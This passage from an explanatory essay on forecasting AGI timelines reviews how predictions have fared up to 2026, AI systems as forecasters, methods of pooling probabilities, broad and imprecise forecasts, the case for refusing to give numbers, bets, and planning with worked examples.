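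In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. If events since April 2025 keep to 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the transition to come somewhat later than the 65% pace implies, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

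Events have been taking about a third longer than in a scenario that many readers considered extreme. The authors' median forecasts were also later than the scenario, so they had expected it to be somewhat fast. But the scenario's revenue figure was too low. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd. That fits the company's securities filing, which showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, as Fortune reported in November 2026.

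### Where caution was right

Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group to expect progress too soon, though not by much. Things they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Some of their longer-range forecasts have done worse. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, or within two years, and both dates have passed. Cotra recalled that some AI company employees had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025, and those dates have passed too.

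Many leaders' predictions can't be scored because they contain no probability. Amodei, for example, said powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Redwood Research assumed this meant a 25% chance, which would give him a very good Brier score of 0.06 if 2026 passes without powerful AI. Reading it as 80% would give him 0.64.

Sceptics have also been right about the economy so far, as AI has had no large effect on GDP or total employment. The nearest thing to an exception is a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The two organisations found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, and named AI as a possible cause.

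This is weak evidence about which side was closer, because most people with early dates had not expected large effects by now either. Todd himself had written that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Suppose a person with an early date for AGI had given a 90% chance of no large effect by the end of 2026, and a person with a late date had given 98%. Seeing no large effect would favour the second person by only 1.09 to 1.

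Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The 2025 results mostly fit that, except for revenue. Customers paid almost twice as much for AI as a group of enthusiasts had expected, presumably because they had some use for it.

### Does accuracy over two years predict accuracy over ten?

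The 2022 tournament was partly meant to find out whose long-range forecasts to believe. The institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 answered questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Keeping only the most accurate forecasters would therefore barely have changed the group's view of the long run. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so skill at forecasting two years ahead may still help in forecasting eighty years ahead.

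In the 2025 survey, too, people who expected machines to match humans at every task by 2030 scored only very slightly lower than people who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because people disagree about whether benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. This is a large part of the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, for example, so they could make identical benchmark forecasts and still expect AGI decades apart.

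Short-range results should count for more when the long-range forecast depends on the same quantity. The superforecasters' median for the time horizon, 3.5 hours by December from 1.5 in April, implies a doubling time of about seven months, while recent measurements give about four. If coding automation requires a one-work-year horizon, it would arrive in October 2031 at the slower rate and June 2029 at the faster one. A forecaster who has been using the slower rate therefore has a reason to bring the date forward by a couple of years. This doesn't apply to a forecaster whose late date rests on doubts about benchmarks, who could have predicted every score correctly and still kept that date.

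The tournament's next questions will be better tests, but they don't resolve until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, which is very little evidence about which group to trust after eight years of waiting.

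### AI as a forecaster

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. A typical system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, asks several models for a probability and combines their answers. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored too close to the superforecasters for the difference to be meaningful. The comparison isn't perfect, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to adjust for the change in questions.

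In live contests, too, the gap between professional forecasters and the best bots has narrowed. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professionals with the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

People also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the first two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

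The results are strong evidence that AI can forecast elections, prices and conflicts a few weeks or months ahead about as well as the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will never do meaningfully better than trained humans at this, because they think such events are too unpredictable. So far AI has caught up with the best people without clearly surpassing them, which we would expect at this point whether or not the prediction is right.

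Long-range forecasts are harder to judge. Scott Alexander asked a system made by the company FutureSearch for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States will halve by 2040. It read hundreds of sources in five minutes, at a cost of $8, and gave a 7% chance. A rival system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%. The agreement suggests that the research was good, but all three could still be wrong. FutureSearch's system had multiplied the chances of overcoming a series of obstacles, from the number of cold viruses to people's reluctance to use nasal sprays, and its answer described the goal as extraordinarily hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration". Its forecast for 2040 therefore depended on an AI timeline, a kind of forecast that nobody has been able to score.

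In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, Alexander also gives a reason why AI might eventually do well on such questions. The result of a football match depends partly on luck that no amount of intelligence can foresee, but whether AGI is within easy reach may depend mostly on existing facts about the technology, which he suggests a clever enough forecaster could work out. This will be hard to test. An AI can't be tested fairly on the past ten years because its training text may contain the answers, and no AI forecaster has existed long enough for a ten-year forecast to come due.

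## Combining, widening or refusing the numbers

Nobody can fully score a forecast of AGI until its date has passed, so people who have to plan now must work with forecasts that disagree. They can combine the forecasts into one number, spread their own probability over more dates, give a range of probabilities, or do without numbers.

### Two ways to combine forecasts

For AI that can do every remote job by the end of 2030, the simple average of A's 50.5% and B's 18.5% is 34.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. It multiplies the two odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. A's odds are 1.02 to 1 and B's are 0.227 to 1, so the combined odds are

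√(1.02 × 0.227) = 0.481

or 32.5%. A two-point difference rarely matters. But if one expert says 25% and another says 0.1%, the average is 12.6% and the geometric mean gives 1.8%. Two people who trust both experts equally could then disagree sevenfold because they combined the same numbers differently.

The methods differ most when one forecast is extreme. If the second expert says 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the average hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls from 1.8% to 0.6%. That helps if the expert has a good reason for such a low number, but not if the expert is overconfident. The average, on the other hand, can be dominated by one forecast that is far too high. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

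A 2021 essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, points out another problem with the geometric mean of odds. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability that AGI will arrive in the 2020s, in the 2030s or later. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their probabilities gives each period a third, but the geometric mean of their odds gives each period 32.5%, which adds up to only 97%. Scaling the numbers up fixes the total, but the answer for the 2020s then depends on whether the other two periods are treated separately or as one.

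### When each method is right

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out when each method gives exactly the right probability. The average is right if one of the two forecasts fits the real situation and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The geometric mean is right if the forecasters have independent evidence but both exaggerate it in a particular way, for example by giving odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1.

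If the experts have independent evidence and don't exaggerate, neither method is right. Suppose two experts both say 25%. If they both started from 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and together their evidence lowers the probability to 10%. If they both started from 10%, each has found evidence for it, and together their evidence raises the probability to 50%. No kind of average can give either result, because any average of 25% and 25% is 25%.

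AI forecasters mostly read the same test results and reports, so treating their evidence as independent would count much of it twice. Averaging their forecasts seems reasonable when they disagree about which model of AI progress is right, as Cotra and Erdil did. It's less clearly right when each forecaster has already taken the other's view into account.

Tammet and colleagues also simulated bets to measure how much money a bettor would lose by choosing the wrong method. When the average was the right method, a bettor who used the geometric mean lost almost nothing. When the evidence was independent, a bettor who used the average typically had only about half as much money after ten rounds as one who combined the evidence correctly. Finding out whether forecasters have separate evidence therefore matters more than choosing between the two kinds of average.

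### Which method has performed better

On real forecasts, the geometric mean has usually had a small advantage. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says it typically beats the average, and cites a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues of about 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions on world politics. In that study, the best results came from pushing the geometric mean further from 50%, which helps when forecasters are too cautious.

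In a comparison on about 850 Metaculus questions, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.130 and the average had 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.116 and 0.122, a larger gain than switching from the average to the geometric mean.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found something similar with AI forecasters in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They combined 1,121 pairs of AI systems' forecasts. The simple average was at least as accurate as both forecasters for 66% of pairs, and the geometric mean for 61%. The figure was 96% for a weighted sum of the probabilities, with each system's weight based on past results.

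That improvement isn't available for AGI timelines, because Peng and colleagues set the weights using hundreds of questions with known answers, and nobody has a record like that on long-range AI forecasts. For A and B, equal weights are a reasonable default, and someone who wants a single number can say "about a third" without choosing a method.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. He thinks lasting disagreement among experts is a reason to do this. Someone with a narrow range must believe that the informed people who disagree with them are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although among equals this happens about half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence.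 Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

He suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice. As a rough calculation, suppose each of them had expected a constant yearly chance, with medians of 4, 13 and 40 years. An equal mixture has a median of about 11 years and an 80% interval from just over 1 year to about 73. Cotra's forecast alone would have an 80% interval from 2 to 43 years. The mixture has a similar median to hers but gives more probability to very early and very late dates.

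One objection is that some of the breadth may come from an imprecise milestone. Ord describes transformative AI with three examples: AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. A reader of the Forethought essay thought these could arrive years apart and so needed separate forecasts. Another replied that AI capable of the last two would speed up AI research so much that the first would soon follow. Ord answers that he wants to know how long people have left to prepare, and that no precise milestone measures this directly.

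Another problem is that disagreement is only useful evidence if people reach their views separately. If forecasters all move towards each other's published numbers, the numbers will converge without anyone learning anything new about AI. One of the essay's critics therefore publishes probabilities close to what he would believe if he ignored other people's opinions. Pooling also works better with such numbers.

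### What broad timelines should do with strong evidence

A broad distribution should still change when strong evidence arrives. Ord gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose he then saw evidence that was four times as likely if transformative AI will arrive in that period as if it won't. His odds would rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%, so his median would move from 2038 to about 2031. If he kept the relative chances of the later dates the same, he would still give about a 6% chance to a wait of more than 100 years.

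In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord explained why recent progress hadn't changed his median. AI has improved fastest on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where it can try a problem many times and check each answer. An AI learning to run a café this way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. He also thinks nobody knows how many abilities AI will still need after it masters the current tests.

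AI has since solved famous mathematical problems, which fits his distinction because other people and computers can check a proof. METR's November report on Anthropic is harder to dismiss, because it concerns AI research itself. Ord had argued that AI might speed up coding without speeding up the choice of experiments or the search for new ideas. If the overall pace of progress has almost doubled, and AI is the main cause, this is evidence against a 2038 median. But it would move the median to 2031 only if such a speedup were about four times as likely when transformative AI arrives within five years as when it arrives later. Someone who accepts Ord's case for a broad distribution still has to estimate that ratio.

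### Giving a range of probabilities

An 80% interval gives a range of dates. A forecaster can also give a range of probabilities for a single date, such as "between 18% and 50% by the end of 2030". Philosophers call this an imprecise probability.

The range can describe how a person would bet. They might pay up to 18p for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens, sell one for 50p or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives one sensible reason for such a gap. A stranger who offers a bet may know something the other person doesn't, so a cautious person wants a better price than their own best estimate.

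The case for ranges is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The probability that a fair coin lands heads is 50%, but someone who has never thought about AI might also answer 50% to a question about it, just because that's in the middle. A range such as 10–90% would show that person's ignorance.

Ranges are less helpful when someone has to act. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 30%. A planner with a forecast of 18–50% can't tell whether to take it. The planner could use the top of the range to be safe, the bottom to avoid waste, or the middle as a compromise, but each means choosing a single number.

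Tammet and colleagues describe a formal version with the same difficulty. It divides the evidence on a question into support, opposition and ignorance. In their example, this gives a probability between 74% and 92%. One standard method for making a decision splits the ignorance equally between yes and no, which gives 83%.

Evidence may also fail to narrow a range. If evidence multiplies the odds by four at both ends, a range of 18.5–50.5% becomes about 48–80%, which is roughly as wide as before. A range of 0–100% never changes, because ordinary evidence cannot move a probability of 0% or 100%.

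A range is therefore most useful when given with a best estimate. A planner who is told "about a third, but I could easily be persuaded of anything from 20% to 50%" knows which number to use now and how much it might change.

### The case for refusing

Some people think that even a range claims too much. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which is about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They describe three ways to justify a probability:

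- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before.
- **A reliable theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- **Personal judgement.** In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers".

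Track records can't easily show whom to believe about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts. Combining forecasts doesn't solve this, because many forecasters may share the same bias.

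They also argue on political grounds that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, it owes the people who lose out a better explanation than a forecaster's intuition.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply all of these objections to timelines. They consider forecasts of AI milestones more meaningful, and think that success in forecasting earlier milestones is some evidence of skill on later ones. A 20% or 50% chance by 2030 is also much easier to test than a one-in-a-million risk. Their worry about timelines is how the questions are worded. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question measured intelligence by exam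 results.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) presents its view of the median outcome without giving probabilities. It recommends policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, and advises governments to build resilience and reduce uncertainty. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns against "the false comfort of prediction".

Yudkowsky dislikes timeline numbers for a different reason. He wrote in December 2025 that he had long objected to people "trading their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs". He thinks it is better to say "I don't know" than to defend a date based on false premises. When people pressed him about Cotra's report, he would say only that its timelines were too long. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about extinction risk, saying that a high number has become a way to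 show which group someone belongs to.

### Replies to the case for refusing

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk well, it's hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

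People who don't state a number still act as if they had one. A government that doesn't prepare for AGI arriving by 2030 is treating it as too unlikely, or too harmless, to be worth the effort. Critics made a similar point about Yudkowsky, who had bet on the world ending by 2030 and suggested that today's children might not live to see kindergarten. One critic thought this implied a median of about 2028 to 2030. Because Yudkowsky never stated a median, people can argue indefinitely about how accurate he was.

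Stated numbers also let readers see opinion changing, even while the probability is below 50%. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They gave 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. That week, a major news outlet ran a headline saying that Russia would not invade.

A dated prediction without a probability is a partial compromise. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) agreed with his opponents that, until at least 2029, AI will remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability. People can check this prediction, but if it is wrong, they won't know whether it was made with 55% or 95% confidence.

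These replies are stronger for timelines than for extinction. Forecasters can learn from the answers to earlier questions about AI progress, and a city or company can prepare for an early date without restricting anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument still applies to bans and other coercive policies, because even an accurate forecaster's private judgement may not be enough reason to limit other people's freedom.

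### What bets on timelines reveal

A bet makes people state a number and pay for being wrong. If B sells A a ticket for 34.5p that pays £1 if the milestone is reached, each expects to make 16p on average. Their willingness to trade suggests they believe their own numbers, though it doesn't show which of them is right.

This works poorly if the milestone changes what money is worth. Suppose A thinks advanced AI will make almost everything cheap, so that an extra £1 will matter only a fifth as much to A if the milestone arrives. With p for A's probability and v for the relative value of money after the milestone, the highest price A should pay is

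p × v / (p × v + 1 − p) = 0.505 × 0.2 / (0.505 × 0.2 + 0.495) = 17%

An observer can't infer A's probability from this price alone. Taking the price as the probability would make A seem more sceptical than B. If A instead expects to lose a job to AI and need the money more, so that £1 matters three times as much, A should pay up to 75p, and the same reading would overstate A's probability.

In the extreme case, the winner may not be alive to collect. Yudkowsky's 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by having Caplan pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

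This makes the bet a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if the world survives. Without interest, he would expect to gain if he put the chance of doom above 50%. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation on the $100, that threshold would fall to about 35%. Accepting the bet therefore suggests a minimum for his probability, but one that depends on interest rates and on how much he values making the point.

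Bets on smaller milestones avoid most of these problems. Money will still be useful if AI reaches a certain test score next year. But as Christiano and Yudkowsky found, people who disagree deeply about AGI may have trouble finding a near-term event to bet on.

### Planning without agreement

The research organisation RAND recommends using forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, it compares AGI to a war over Taiwan. Military planners prepare for such a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether it is plausible, how much damage it would do and whether anyone is ready.

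RAND also advises governments to decide in advance what would make them revise plans that assume a long wait. Its two examples are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI that automates more than half of AI research.

Different policies need different triggers. Safety rules should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can respond to what is happening to jobs. RAND also wants forecasters to estimate how AI progress would change under different policies, because a government can't tell from a 20% forecast alone whether its actions would make a difference.

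Triggers work only if somebody can tell when they have been met. AI companies hold the best figures on how much of their research AI has automated, and Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence before publication. RAND recommends that companies track this automation in a standard way that would let them share the data.

Scenarios don't remove the need for probabilities either. Planners can imagine more plausible disasters than they can prepare for, and to choose among them they need at least a rough idea of which are more likely.

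Ord warns against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whatever is convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because that is more likely. Governments also can't wait until the uncertainty is resolved, because by then they may have only the crudest responses left.

He thinks governments should prepare more for AI arriving early, but he also defends slow projects. Suppose a project produces its benefits at the end of 2030 and is worthless if AI arrives first. That risk reduces its expected value to 49.5% of what it would otherwise be on A's numbers, and to 81.5% on B's. If the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one, both A and B should choose it. Some of his readers still think most people should work on scenarios where AI arrives early, because society would be least prepared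 then and plans can be more specific.

### When A and B should do the same thing

Suppose A and B advise a city where many people work remotely. A retraining plan would prevent £20 million of losses if AI can do every remote job by the end of 2030, and would otherwise be useless. If the city cares only about the average result, the plan is worth buying when

probability > cost of the plan / loss it prevents

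| Cost of the plan | Probability needed | A's advice (50.5%) | B's advice (18.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 10% | Buy | Buy |
| £6 million | 30% | Buy | Don't buy |
| £12 million | 60% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

A and B give different advice only if the plan costs between £3.7 million and £10.1 million. Outside that range, they would agree on what to do despite their disagreement about AI. The choice between the average and the geometric mean changes the advice only if the plan costs between £6.5 million and £6.9 million. With experts who say 25% and 0.1%, that choice would change the advice for any cost between about £0.4 million and £2.5 million.

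If the plan costs £6 million, B can decide in advance what evidence would change the advice. B's odds would have to rise from 0.227 to 0.429, which takes evidence about twice as likely to appear if the milestone is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. The evidence also has to arrive in time to act on it, so if retraining takes two years, evidence that arrives in 2029 is too late. The city might therefore pay a small amount now to design the plan and line up teachers, so that it can start quickly.

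A and B might also disagree about the losses. If B thinks the plan would prevent £60 million of losses instead of £20 million, the probability needed to justify the £6 million plan falls to 10%, and B should recommend buying it without changing the forecast.
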